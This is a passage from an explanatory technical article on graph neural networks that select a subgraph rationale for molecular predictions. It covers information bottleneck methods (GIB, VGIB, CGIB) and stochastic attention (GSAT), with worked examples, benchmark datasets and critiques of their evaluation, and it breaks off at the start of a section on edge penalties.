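# Graph Neural Networks That Select a Rationale: Information Bottlenecks, Stochastic Attention and Causal Subgraphs for Molecules

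## Graph networks that select a subgraph and predict from it

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges. Chemists use these networks to predict properties of molecules, such as whether a compound dissolves in water or causes mutations, and they often want to know which part of the molecule led to a prediction. An ordinary network returns only the prediction. A family of models developed between 2020 and 2022 builds the explanation into the network. One part of the network selects a subgraph of the input, and another part makes a prediction from that subgraph.

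The *selector*, which papers also call the extractor, detector, generator or explainer, picks a subgraph of the molecule called the *rationale*. The *predictor*, or classifier, maps the rationale to a label. The rest of the molecule is the *complement*. Proponents claim that the rationale shows what the prediction is based on, and that a model which predicts from the right subgraph will generalize better to unfamiliar data.

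### Molecules as graphs

The molecule 4-chloronitrobenzene has a ring of six carbon atoms, with a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygens, written NO₂) at one end and a chlorine atom at the other. Leaving out hydrogen, its graph has ten nodes, the atoms, and ten edges, the bonds. Each node and edge starts with a short list of numbers. *Open Graph Benchmark* (Hu, Fey and colleagues, 2020) uses nine numbers for each atom, including its atomic number, its formal charge and whether it is in a ring, and three for each bond.

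The network then updates these lists by message passing, a scheme under which Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, brought together at least eight earlier models. Write $x_i$ for the current vector of atom $i$ and $d_{ij}$ for the features of the bond between atoms $i$ and $j$. One step is

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = U\Big(x_i,\ \sum_{j \text{ bonded to } i} M(x_i, x_j, d_{ij})\Big),$$

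where $M$, which computes a message, and $U$, which updates the atom, are functions with learned weights. Every atom collects a message from each neighbour, adds the messages up, and combines the sum with its own vector.

After one step the nitrogen's vector reflects its two oxygens and the carbon next to it. After five steps it can also reflect the chlorine, which is five bonds away. The baseline networks that Hu and colleagues train have five layers, so the nitrogen's final vector contains information about most of the molecule, and any explanation score computed from it may depend on atoms far from the nitrogen.

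Pooling, also called readout, combines the ten vectors into one, usually by summing or averaging them. The result must be the same regardless of the order in which the file lists the atoms, and sums and averages meet this requirement. A final layer maps the pooled vector to a prediction, such as the probability that the molecule is mutagenic.

### Selector and predictor

The two-part model puts a selection step in front of this. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to find Them*, write it as

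$$f(G) = g(e(G)),$$

with $G$ the input graph, $e$ the selector and $g$ the predictor. The selector runs message passing on the whole molecule and gives each edge (or each node) a score $p$ between 0 and 1, the edge probability. A hard mask keeps the edges above some threshold, or the $k$ highest, and deletes the others. A soft mask keeps every edge and multiplies its messages by a weight between 0 and 1. The predictor then runs message passing and pooling on what comes through. Only with a hard mask does the predictor receive the rationale and nothing else. Under a soft mask an edge with weight 0.1 still passes a tenth of its message.

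Both parts train together, on labels alone. Nobody tells the selector which subgraph is right.

The idea came from text classification. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained one network to pick words from a beer review, called the rationale, and another to predict the reviewer's ratings from those words. A good rationale for a five-star appearance rating would be the phrase about the beer's ruby red-amber colour. The training loss was the prediction error plus one penalty for the number of words picked and another for picking them in scattered pieces. On reviews in which annotators had marked the topic of each sentence, 96% of the words that the model picked for appearance were in sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a model that used ordinary attention weights.

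The main alternative is post-hoc explanation, which explains a model after it has been trained. *GNNExplainer* (2019) searches, separately for each prediction, for the edges and features that matter most to the trained model. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces PGExplainer, which trains one small network to explain predictions for all molecules. This network scores each edge using the trained model's vectors for the edge's two ends. PGExplainer then samples a soft mask from the scores and runs the trained model on the masked graph. Training adjusts the scores until the prediction on the masked graph matches the prediction on the full one. PGExplainer closely resembles a selector, but its predictor stays frozen and its training target is the model's own output rather than the true label.

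Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, argue that the frozen predictor is a weakness. It was trained on whole molecules but the explainer gives it fragments, so its output may be a poor guide to what a fragment reveals about the label. They also found that the results are sensitive to which trained model the explainer is given. The usual score is ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the expected subgraph ranks above a randomly chosen edge from elsewhere. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. On a set of molecules labelled for mutagenicity, Luo and colleagues had reported 87.3% for PGExplainer with a selected pre-trained model. Miao and colleagues ran PGExplainer on ten independently trained models and got an average of 60.9%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

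These numbers come from proponents of a rival method, though the objection itself seems sound. A jointly trained predictor at least learns on the kind of fragment it will later receive. But post-hoc methods, unlike joint training, can be applied to a model already in use without changing its predictions.

### Entropy and mutual information

Much of the theory of these models uses two quantities. The entropy of a variable $Y$, $H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$, measures in bits how uncertain its value is. The mutual information between $A$ and $Y$ is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

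$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A).$$

Suppose a collection holds eight different molecules, four of them mutagenic. A molecule picked at random is equally likely to be mutagenic or not, so the entropy of the label is $H(Y) = 1$ bit. Four of the eight contain a nitro group, and three of those four are mutagenic. Of the four without a nitro group, one is mutagenic. Once we know whether the group is present, the more likely label has probability 3/4 in both cases, which leaves an entropy of 0.81 bits. The mutual information between nitro group and label is therefore $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$ bits. It would be 1 bit if the nitro group occurred in exactly the mutagenic molecules. A carbon ring that occurs in all eight molecules has zero mutual information with the label.

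The same quantity measures how much a rationale reveals about the input. Identifying one molecule among eight equally likely ones takes 3 bits, while a rationale that reveals only whether a nitro group is present carries 1 bit about the molecule if half of the eight have one. Several of these models use an information bottleneck, an objective that rewards information about the label and penalizes information about the rest of the input.

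However, mutual information does not distinguish causation from correlation. If chlorine occurred in the same four molecules as the nitro group, it would also carry 0.19 bits about the label, regardless of its chemical role.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Suppose a model predicts that 4-chloronitrobenzene is mutagenic and selects the nitro group as its rationale. That rationale can be good in two different ways.

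*Plausibility* is how well the rationale matches the subgraph that people consider correct. If chemists have marked the nitro group, a rationale consisting of exactly that group is fully plausible. Computing the score requires only the rationale and the chemists' marks, not information about how the model reached its prediction.

*Faithfulness* is how well the rationale matches what the model used. Researchers can't measure this directly, so they change the molecule and check whether the prediction changes. A rationale is *sufficient* if changing the complement doesn't change the prediction, and *necessary* if changing the rationale does. For example, if the rationale is the nitro group, the model should still predict "mutagenic" without the chlorine, but should predict something else without the nitro group. Azzolin and colleagues sort existing tests by which of these properties they measure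 and how they change the graph. Some tests delete the rationale or the complement, some delete edges at random, and some swap in the complement of another graph.

These tests run the altered molecule through the whole model again, including the selector. If they held the rationale fixed and re-ran only the predictor, every rationale from a hard mask would automatically count as sufficient, because the predictor never receives the complement.

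In the two-part design, a rationale can be unfaithful even though the predictor receives nothing else, because the selector receives the whole molecule and its choice can depend on any part of it. For example, a selector might pick the nitro group when the molecule contains chlorine and a piece of the carbon ring when it does not, while the predictor outputs "mutagenic" whenever it receives a nitro group. The chlorine then decides every prediction but never appears in a rationale. For 4-chloronitrobenzene, the nitro group is a plausible explanation, but it is wrong about the model. Removing the chlorine would reveal the error, because the prediction would flip. Azzolin and colleagues deliberately trained networks to give highly plausible rationales while relying on attributes outside them.

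The opposite case, a rationale that is faithful but implausible, is more useful. If a model predicts from the chlorine and marks it as the rationale, a chemist who sees this learns that something went wrong in training.

The tests can mislead, because deleting half a molecule may leave a graph unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may shift the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk in their proposed sufficiency test because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a misleading explanation that passes.

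### Four recurring datasets

Four collections of graphs appear again and again in this literature. Two are synthetic, so their makers know what determines the label.

**BA-2Motifs** comes from Luo and colleagues. Each graph starts from a Barabási–Albert graph, a random network in which new nodes attach mostly to nodes that already have many links. Half of the graphs have a small "house" attached, and the other half have a ring of five nodes. The attached piece, called the motif, determines which of two classes the graph belongs to, so it is the expected rationale. The paper gives the number of graphs as 800 in its text and 1,000 in its table of statistics. The table's totals work out to 25 nodes per graph.

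**Spurious-Motif** adds a trap. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, join one of three motifs (cycle, house or crane) to one of three larger bases (tree, ladder or wheel). The motif alone fixes the label. In the training data, however, each motif $C$ has a partner among the bases $S$, and the two occur together at a rate $b$ that the experimenter sets:

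$$P(S) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } S = C \\ (1-b)/2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

At $b = 1/3$ the base gives no information about the label. At $b = 0.9$ it gives about 1.02 of the label's 1.58 bits of information, and a network that uses only the base would be right 90% of the time in training. It would be right only a third of the time in testing, because motifs and bases are paired at random in the test data. The base is a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it.

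Two details of the construction make the results harder to interpret. The test graphs are also much larger than the training graphs, with 89 nodes on average against 25, so a fall in accuracy need not come from the shortcut. When Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary network on a balanced version with no shortcut, it reached only 43% on the test graphs, compared with 34% at $b = 0.9$. The change in size probably explains most of that shortfall. Wu and colleagues also decide when to stop training using a validation set free of the false correlation, which someone with only biased data would not have. The full set has 9,000 graphs for training, 3,000 for validation and 6,000 for testing.

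**Mutag** consists of 4,337 real molecules of about 30 atoms each, labeled by whether they cause mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium* (*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, 2024). The expected rationale is a nitro group or an amine group (NH₂). Luo and colleagues chose these groups because carbon rings carrying either one are known mutagens, but the rings occur in both classes, so they reasoned that the groups must make the difference. That is reasonable chemistry, but it is an assumption about the data, and *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2021) states that the dataset has no true motifs marked.

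The non-mutagenic molecules have no expected rationale, so Miao and colleagues, following Luo and colleagues, score rationales only on mutagens that contain one of the two groups. They also split the whole collection into 80% for training and 20% for validation, so they score rationales on molecules already used for one or the other. A high score on Mutag is therefore evidence that the rationales are plausible for these mutagens.

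**OGBG-Molhiv** (Molhiv) is the largest of the four, with 41,127 molecules averaging 25.5 atoms and 27.5 bonds, according to *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* (2020). Each molecule is labeled by whether it inhibits HIV replication. Hu and colleagues, who maintain the dataset as part of their benchmark, score predictions by ROC-AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above a randomly chosen inactive one.

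Hu and colleagues divide the molhiv data by scaffold. A molecule's scaffold, as *BenchMake* (2025) defines it, is its core ring system and the atoms that link the rings, without the side chains. The scaffold of 4-chloronitrobenzene, for example, is the bare carbon ring. This split puts structurally different molecules in the training and test sets, which they consider closer to a chemist's situation when trying new compounds than a random split. Molhiv can be used to test whether a two-part model predicts well on unfamiliar structures, but not whether its rationales are plausible, because it has no expected rationale for any molecule.

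## Selecting a subgraph with an information bottleneck

A selector trained only to reduce prediction error has no reason to leave anything out, because the whole molecule contains at least as much information about the label as any part of it. An information bottleneck supplies a reason by putting a price on information about the input. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition*, applied this principle to the choice of a subgraph. With $G$ for the molecule, $G_S$ for the rationale and $Y$ for the label, the selector should maximize

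$$I(G_S;Y) - \beta\, I(G_S;G).$$

The first term is the information the rationale gives about the label, and the second is the information it gives about the molecule. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for each bit of information about the molecule.

Suppose there are four equally likely molecules, each with the same carbon ring. One position on the ring carries either a nitro group or a methyl group (CH₃), and another carries either chlorine or bromine. A molecule is mutagenic exactly when it has the nitro group. The label carries one bit of information, and identifying the molecule takes two. At $\beta = 0.5$, the possible selections score as follows.

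| Selected part | $I(G_S;Y)$ | $I(G_S;G)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole molecule | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Nitro or methyl group | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chlorine or bromine | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selecting only the group that decides the label scores $1-\beta$, which is the highest score when $0 < \beta < 1$. At $\beta = 0$, selecting the whole molecule scores equally well, and at $\beta = 1$, so does selecting nothing. When $\beta > 1$, selecting nothing scores highest.

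The ring occurs in all four molecules and so carries no information. Adding it to the nitro or methyl group therefore leaves the score at 0.5. The objective doesn't require the selected atoms to have any chemical bearing on the label. A selector that picked one ring carbon for mutagens and two for the other molecules would also score 0.5.

Miao and colleagues object to the simpler method of forcing a choice by capping the number of atoms or bonds, because the relevant parts of molecules vary too much in size. The groups that make a molecule soluble in water, such as OH and NH₂, are small, while those that make it insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to C₁₀H₉. A molecule may also have several such groups in different places. In the four-molecule example, a rule of keeping exactly three atoms would fit the nitro group but would add two ring carbons to the methyl group, which is one atom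 without its hydrogens.

### How the 2020 method works

Yu and colleagues' selector runs message passing on the whole molecule, then gives each atom a probability of belonging to the rationale and a probability of belonging to the complement, which add up to 1. The model represents the rationale as the sum of all the atoms' vectors, each multiplied by that atom's rationale probability. This is a soft mask on atoms, but Yu and colleagues expect the probabilities to move close to 0 or 1 during training.

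Message passing happens before the weighting, so the predictor still receives some information about atoms outside the rationale, even if every probability is exactly 0 or 1.

The first term of the objective is easy to handle. The predictor's ordinary training loss gives a lower bound on $I(G_S;Y)$, up to a constant, so reducing the loss raises the bound. For the second term, an exact calculation would require the probability of every possible subgraph. Yu and colleagues estimate it instead, using a formula due to Donsker and Varadhan:

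$$I(G_S;G) = \sup_f \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{own}}\big[f(G,G_S)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{mixed}}\big[e^{f(G,G_S)}\big]\Big).$$

Here $f$ is any function that assigns a number to a molecule and a rationale. The first average runs over molecules paired with their own rationales, and the second over molecules paired with rationales drawn at random from the whole collection. In the four-molecule example, let the rationale be the nitro or methyl group. A molecule always matches its own rationale, and it matches a random rationale half the time. The best $f$ gives $\log 2$ to pairs that match and minus infinity to pairs that don't. The first average is then $\log 2$, the second term is $\log(\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0) = 0$, and the difference is $\log 2$, or one bit. If the rationale were always empty, both kinds of pairs would have the same distribution, and no $f$ could raise the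 difference above zero.

In practice, $f$ is another neural network, which encodes the molecule and the rationale, joins the two vectors and outputs a number. Training uses two nested loops. The inner loop holds the selector fixed and trains $f$ for a set number of steps to maximize the estimate. The outer loop then holds $f$ fixed and takes one step on the selector and predictor to lower the prediction loss plus $\beta$ times the estimate. After that, $f$ returns to its starting weights and the inner loop begins again. Yu and colleagues tested the procedure on a toy problem with two single-number variables, which are much easier to compare than whole molecules. With 20,000 samples and 150 inner steps per round, the true mutual information fell along with the estimate.

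The outer loss has one more part, a connectivity term. If training starts badly, an atom's two probabilities may stay close together, and the model may then put all atoms on one side. Let $S$ be the table of probabilities, with one row per atom, and let $A$ be the matrix that has a 1 for every bonded pair of atoms. The term is

$$L_{\text{con}} = \big\lVert \text{Norm}(S^\top A S) - I_2 \big\rVert_F,$$

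where Norm divides each row by its sum, $I_2$ is the two-by-two identity matrix and the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The product $S^\top A S$ counts bonds within the rationale, within the complement and between the two.

For 4-chloronitrobenzene, selecting the nitro group cuts one bond and gives a term of 0.30. Leaving every atom at one half gives 1.0, and selecting the two oxygens and the chlorine, which share no bonds, gives 1.44. The term therefore favours compact subgraphs in which each atom is clearly selected or left out. It also reintroduces an assumption about the subgraph's shape, which makes selection harder when two distant groups determine the property together.

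### Results on molecules

Yu and colleagues tested the rationales on molecules from ZINC, a set of 250,000 compounds, using four calculated properties. QED is a drug-likeness score between 0 and 1, and DRD2 is the probability of activity at a dopamine receptor. The other two are log-scale estimates of how human and mouse liver preparations break the compound down. For each property they kept only molecules with high values (at least 0.85 for QED, 0.5 for DRD2 and 2 for the liver measures), and they used 85% for training, 5% for validation and 10% for testing. They calculated the property of the selected fragment as if it were a whole molecule, then took the absolute difference between that value and the original molecule's. The comparison methods selected the atoms with the highest attention weights.

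| Method | QED | DRD2 | Human liver | Mouse liver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, top 50% of atoms | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Attention, top 70% of atoms | 0.41 | 0.16 | 1.18 | 1.69 |
| Bottleneck without connectivity term | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Bottleneck without information penalty | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 1.20 |
| Full bottleneck | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

The full method has the smallest difference in every column, though by varying margins, and both added terms help. For QED, the improvement over 70% attention is 0.03, with a spread of about 0.1 across molecules. A difference of 0.38 means a typical fragment scores only around 0.5 where its molecule scored at least 0.85. The DRD2 result is much stronger.

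It is less clear that this measures the quality of an explanation. The test measures whether a fragment would have the property by itself, which is neither plausibility nor faithfulness as defined above. Keeping the whole molecule would give a perfect difference of zero. Fragment size is fixed in the attention methods but learned in the bottleneck, so size may account for part of the gap, although the liver columns show that a larger fragment doesn't always give a smaller difference.

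In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues added 30% spurious edges to the graphs in MUTAG (a separate and much smaller collection than the Mutag set described earlier), so they knew which edges the methods should keep. The bottleneck kept 49% of the real edges, compared with 32% for the better attention method, and its precision (the share of kept edges that were real) was 69%. But if the added edges number 30% of the originals, then 77% of all edges are real, and none of the methods exceeded the 77% precision expected from keeping edges at random.

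Adding the bottleneck to four standard networks raised their accuracy on the unaltered MUTAG graphs by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points, which is less than the 6 to 10 points by which accuracy varied between test folds.

Miao and colleagues later ran the method with ten random seeds and scored its rationales against the expected ones by ROC-AUC. On Mutag it averaged 91%, compared with 61% to 62% for three post-hoc methods. On BA-2Motifs it averaged 86% with a standard deviation of 28 points, so some runs found the motif and others did very poorly. On Spurious-Motif with $b = 0.9$ it averaged 47%, about the same as guessing. The model still predicted more accurately there than an ordinary network (46% against 39%), so higher accuracy does not show that the selector has found the right subgraph.

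### Why the penalty is hard to control

Some of this instability probably comes from the estimator. The Donsker–Varadhan expression is a lower bound on the mutual information for any $f$, and equals it only for the best $f$. The outer loop minimizes this bound, which it can do either by removing information from the rationale or by changing the rationale in ways the current $f$ doesn't detect. The exponential also adds noise, since a few mixed pairs with large values of $f$ can dominate the average. In *Recognizing Predictive Substructures with Subgraph Information Bottleneck* (2021), an extended version of the work, Yu, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error. But training curves published in 2022 show the estimate dropping below zero, which true mutual information can't do.

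A second difficulty would remain even with a perfect estimator. The penalized quantity $I(G_S;G)$ equals $H(G_S) - H(G_S \mid G)$. Yu and colleagues' selector is deterministic, so for given weights the same molecule always yields the same rationale. $H(G_S \mid G)$ is therefore zero, and the penalty reduces to $H(G_S)$, the entropy of the rationale. Miao and colleagues argue that this favours small subgraphs, although the method was supposed to limit information without limiting size. There are far fewer small graphs than large ones, so small rationales have a lower maximum entropy. If the rationale were a single atom of one of eight elements, for example, its entropy could not exceed 3 bits.

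The selector tends to choose small pieces because large pieces of real molecules usually differ from one molecule to the next. But a large piece that occurs in every molecule, like the ring in the example, has no entropy and adds nothing to the information penalty.

Soft weights don't solve the problem either. Multiplying an atom's vector by 0.1 makes it shorter, but the network can undo this by multiplying it by ten, so in principle no information is lost until the weight reaches zero. To remove information gradually, a model needs randomness. Suppose the selector in the four-molecule example always keeps the nitro or methyl group and keeps the halogen with probability $q$. The rationale then carries $1+q$ bits about the molecule, and training can lower $q$ in small steps. Miao and colleagues' model, GSAT, removes information this way by keeping or dropping edges at random.

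### Noise in place of an estimator

The variational graph information bottleneck (VGIB, 2022) adds random noise to the atoms' vectors. According to the survey *Graph Learning* (2025), the model learns a probability for each atom that controls how much of the atom's content is replaced by noise. Noise in an important part of the molecule raises the prediction loss, so training should move the noise to other parts.

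A network first computes a vector $h_i$ for each atom by message passing and assigns the atom a probability $p_i$ of being kept. The vector stays unchanged with probability $p_i$ and otherwise is replaced by a random one. The random vectors are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the atom vectors in that molecule, so that the replacements look like typical atoms. The choice between keeping and replacing a vector is discrete and has no gradient, so training uses a continuous random number $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1 instead. After training, the atoms with $p_i \ge 0.5$ form the rationale, so the user doesn't have to choose its size.

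With Gaussian noise the penalty has a formula, and the inner loop disappears. For a molecule of $m$ atoms whose vectors the model sums or averages, it is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12 \log A + \frac{A}{2m} + \frac{B^2}{2m}, \qquad A = \sum_j (1-\lambda_j)^2, \quad B = \sum_j \lambda_j\,\frac{h_j-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

$A$ measures how much noise was added, and $B$ measures how far the kept atoms lie from the molecule's average. For one component of the vectors in a molecule of ten atoms, keeping three atoms raises the penalty through $A$ by 0.03 compared with replacing everything. Keeping nine raises it by 0.70, and keeping all ten makes it infinite. If the three kept atoms each lie one standard deviation above the average, $B$ adds another 0.45. The penalty for small rationales therefore depends mostly on how unusual the kept atoms are. Two atoms that deviate in opposite directions cancel out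 in $B$, so keeping them can add almost nothing to the penalty.

That cancellation follows from an approximation. The formula bounds the information in the pooled vector, but the objective concerns the noisy graph before pooling. Pooling can only lose information, so the graph may contain more than the bound allows. The VGIB paper names this as a limitation.

The clearest gain was speed. Training on the QED molecules took 147 seconds, compared with 1,713 for the 2020 method and about 142 for attention. The difference between fragment and molecule fell from 0.38 to 0.32 for QED, from 0.37 to 0.34 for human liver and from 0.72 to 0.69 for mouse liver. These reductions are small relative to the standard deviations of 0.12, 0.28 and 0.58. Training also included the prediction loss on the complete molecule without added noise, so the predictor learned from whole molecules as well as rationales.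 Later models kept the noise, including *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck* (2023), which combines it with learned prototypes, typical patterns that the model compares with each selected subgraph.

### Pairs of molecules

Many chemical properties belong to two molecules together, such as how well a compound dissolves in a given solvent. The relevant part of one molecule may then depend on the other. Lee, Hyun and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Graph Information Bottleneck for Molecular Relational Learning*, give the example of a carbon attached to a CF₃ group, which lowers solubility in water but may matter little in oil. Their model, CGIB, selects a rationale from the first molecule $G^1$ given the second, $G^2$, by minimizing

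$$-I(Y;G_S^1 \mid G^2) + \beta\, I(G^1;G_S^1 \mid G^2).$$

The model compares every atom of one molecule with every atom of the other and appends to each atom's vector a summary of the partner, weighted by similarity. It then injects noise as VGIB does. To implement the penalty, Lee and colleagues split it in two:

$$I(G^1;G_S^1 \mid G^2) = I(G_S^1;G^1,G^2) - I(G_S^1;G^2).$$

The noise limits the first part. Because the second part has a minus sign, it rewards rationales whose vectors carry information about the partner. One version of the model encourages this by predicting the partner's vector from the rationale's. Another uses a contrastive loss, which pulls the vectors of true pairs together and pushes those of other pairs apart.

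Lee and colleagues compared CGIB with CIGIN, the pair model it builds on. On 17,276 pairs of dyes and solvents, CGIB reduced the typical error in the predicted absorption wavelength from 19.3 to 17.9 nanometres. On five datasets of solvation energies, it reduced the error by 4% to 10%. The splits were random, and the absorption data contain only 6,416 different dyes, so a dye in the test set had often appeared in training with another solvent.

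In a harder test, the models predicted whether two drugs interact. When all the drugs had appeared in training, CGIB raised ROC-AUC on one dataset from CIGIN's 93.3% to 94.7%. When the test pairs included new drugs, it raised ROC-AUC from 74.0% to 74.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Both models scored about twenty points lower with new drugs.

In an ablation on the dye data, compressing the first molecule without regard to its partner, as VGIB does, worked better than using no bottleneck, and conditioning the compression on the partner worked better still. Penalizing information about both molecules without the reward sometimes did worse than using no bottleneck. These results are reasonable evidence that the conditioning helps when solvents vary.

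CGIB also reduced the error on FreeSolv, from 0.905 to 0.831. All 560 compounds in this dataset are paired with the same solvent, water, so conditioning on the solvent can make no difference. Lee and colleagues selected $\beta = 10^{-10}$ for this dataset, so a penalty of ten units would add a billionth to the loss, while the squared error on test molecules was about 0.7. The gain must therefore come from something other than compression, perhaps from the random noise or from the extra loss that CGIB, like VGIB, computes on complete molecules. The selected values of $\beta$ for the other solvation datasets were also small, between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-8}$ for the same version of the model.

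These values don't fit the theory well. Lee and colleagues prove that at $\beta = 1$ the objective is an upper bound on how much information the rationale contains about parts of the molecule that are irrelevant to the label, but in their experiments this setting consistently gave the worst predictions. In an example molecule, the model concentrated on the aromatic ring at $\beta = 1$, while at $\beta = 0.01$ it selected larger parts that the researchers judged more relevant to the reaction.

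Most of the evidence on the rationales themselves is of this kind. For one dye, CGIB selected a part containing nitrogen and carbon when the solvent was benzene, and a part containing oxygen and carbon when it was ethanol or one of three other solvents. Lee and colleagues explain the switch by polarity, since polar parts interact with polar solvents. They classify two of these four solvents as nonpolar, and conjecture that for those two the OH group provides enough local polarity. The explanation is chemically plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the selections and had no marked rationales to test it against.

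Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Substructure Extraction for Molecular Relational Learning with Interactive Graph Information Bottleneck*, argue that conditioning on the whole of the other molecule adds irrelevant detail. Their model selects a rationale from each molecule and conditions each rationale on the other. Because each choice depends on the other, the model alternates between them. It starts with the whole first molecule, uses it to select part of the second, uses that part to narrow down the first, and repeats. It keeps VGIB's noise and the extra loss on complete molecules. Zhang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier methods on dye, solvation and drug-interaction data, much of which Lee and colleagues also used. *I2Mole* (2026) instead merges the two molecules into one graph by connecting atoms across them indiscriminately, then prunes the connections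 with a bottleneck. The rationale can therefore include interactions between the molecules, such as hydrogen bonds.

Other recent work questions whether compression is enough. *Subgraph Information Bottleneck with Causal Dependency for Stable Molecular Relational Learning* criticizes earlier bottlenecks for ignoring causal relations among substructures, and *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) notes that the objective alone doesn't guarantee a purely causal subgraph. *Pre-training Graph Neural Networks on 2D and 3D Molecular Structures* (2025) keeps a bottleneck but uses the BRICS algorithm, rather than the network, to choose functional groups. BRICS cuts each molecule into non-overlapping fragments according to chemical rules, so the fragments are the same whichever property the network later learns to predict.

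## Stochastic attention in GSAT

Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT), which Miao and colleagues published in 2022, keeps the bottleneck objective but removes information by dropping edges at random during training. The selector learns how likely each edge is to stay. Dropping an edge that matters for the label raises the prediction error, so training makes that edge nearly certain to stay, while other edges are still dropped at random. GSAT needs no inner estimation loop or connectivity term. A hundred passes through the Molhiv data took about 15 minutes, compared with about 150 hours for the 2020 bottleneck method.

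### One training step

For 4-chloronitrobenzene, a training step goes as follows.

1. A graph network runs message passing on the whole molecule and gives each of the ten atoms a vector.
2. For each of the ten bonds, a small network takes the vectors of the two atoms and outputs an edge probability $p$.
3. The model draws a random weight $\alpha$ for each bond. A high $p$ makes a weight near 1 likely, and a low $p$ makes a weight near 0 likely.
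4. The same graph network runs on the molecule again, multiplying every message along a bond by that bond's $\alpha$.
5. Pooling and a final layer turn the new atom vectors into a prediction.

The selector and the predictor share all their layers except the last ones.

A true coin flip, which keeps or deletes a bond outright, has no gradient with respect to $p$. GSAT therefore uses an approximation called the Gumbel-softmax trick. It takes a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and computes

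$$\alpha = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\Big]\right).$$

The randomness now comes from $u$, so $\alpha$ can be differentiated with respect to $p$ during training. The weight $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5 with probability $p$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the draws come to 0 or 1. Miao and colleagues keep it at 1, so many draws fall in between. For example, with $p = 0.7$, the values $u = 0.1$, $0.5$ and $0.9$ give weights of 0.21, 0.70 and 0.95. GSAT therefore trains with a noisy soft mask. After training, it drops the noise and uses $p$ as the edge's weight.

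On molecules, Miao and colleagues found it better to score atoms than to score bonds directly. The selector gives each atom a probability, the model draws a weight for each atom, and a bond's weight is the product of its two atoms' weights. If two neighbouring atoms each had probability 0.5 and the draws were true coin flips, the model would keep the bond between them a quarter of the time.

In both versions the mask acts only on messages. An atom that loses all its bonds still enters the pooling step with its own features, so the predictor can detect the chlorine in 4-chloronitrobenzene even when the carbon–chlorine bond has weight zero.

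### Two bounds

As before, the objective is a large $I(G_S;Y)$ and a small $I(G_S;G)$. Both terms depend on distributions that cannot be computed, so Miao and colleagues replace each with a bound. The bounds use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum P\log(P/Q)$, which measures how much a distribution $P$ differs from a distribution $Q$ and is never negative.

For the first term, the unknown is $P(Y \mid G_S)$, the true probability of a label given a rationale. The predictor supplies its own version, $P_\theta(Y \mid G_S)$, and

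$$I(G_S;Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(Y\mid G_S)\big] + H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}\big(P(Y\mid G_S)\,\|\,P_\theta(Y\mid G_S)\big)\big].$$

Dropping the last part leaves the same lower bound that the 2020 method used, so the first term again becomes the ordinary prediction loss.

For the second term, the selector itself defines $P_\phi(G_S \mid G)$, the probability of drawing a given rationale from a given molecule. The unknown is $P(G_S)$, how often that rationale turns up across all molecules. Miao and colleagues put a fixed distribution $Q$ in its place:

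$$I(G_S;G) = \mathbb{E}_G\big[\text{KL}(P_\phi(G_S\mid G)\,\|\,Q)\big] - \text{KL}(P(G_S)\,\|\,Q) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_G\big[\text{KL}(P_\phi(G_S\mid G)\,\|\,Q)\big].$$

This is an upper bound for any choice of $Q$, so a low value guarantees that the rationale carries little information about the molecule. The 2020 method's lower bound gave no such guarantee.

GSAT's $Q$ ignores the molecule's structure. It takes the number of atoms and joins every pair with the same probability $r$. Because the selector's draws are independent of one another once the molecule is fixed, the divergence splits into a sum with one term per pair of atoms. A pair without a bond contributes $\log\frac{1}{1-r}$ whatever the selector does, so it has no effect on training. A bonded pair contributes

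$$p\log\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}.$$

The sum of these terms over all bonds, multiplied by $\beta$, is GSAT's entire penalty.

The bound is a very loose estimate of information. In 4-chloronitrobenzene, the 35 pairs of atoms without a bond alone add 42 nats at $r = 0.7$ (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Identifying one molecule among all 41,127 in Molhiv takes only 10.6 nats. The excess is constant, so it does not harm training, but the bound's value does not measure the amount of information in a rationale.

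### Why unneeded edges settle near r

The penalty for one edge, in nats, looks like this for the two values of $r$ that Miao and colleagues use:

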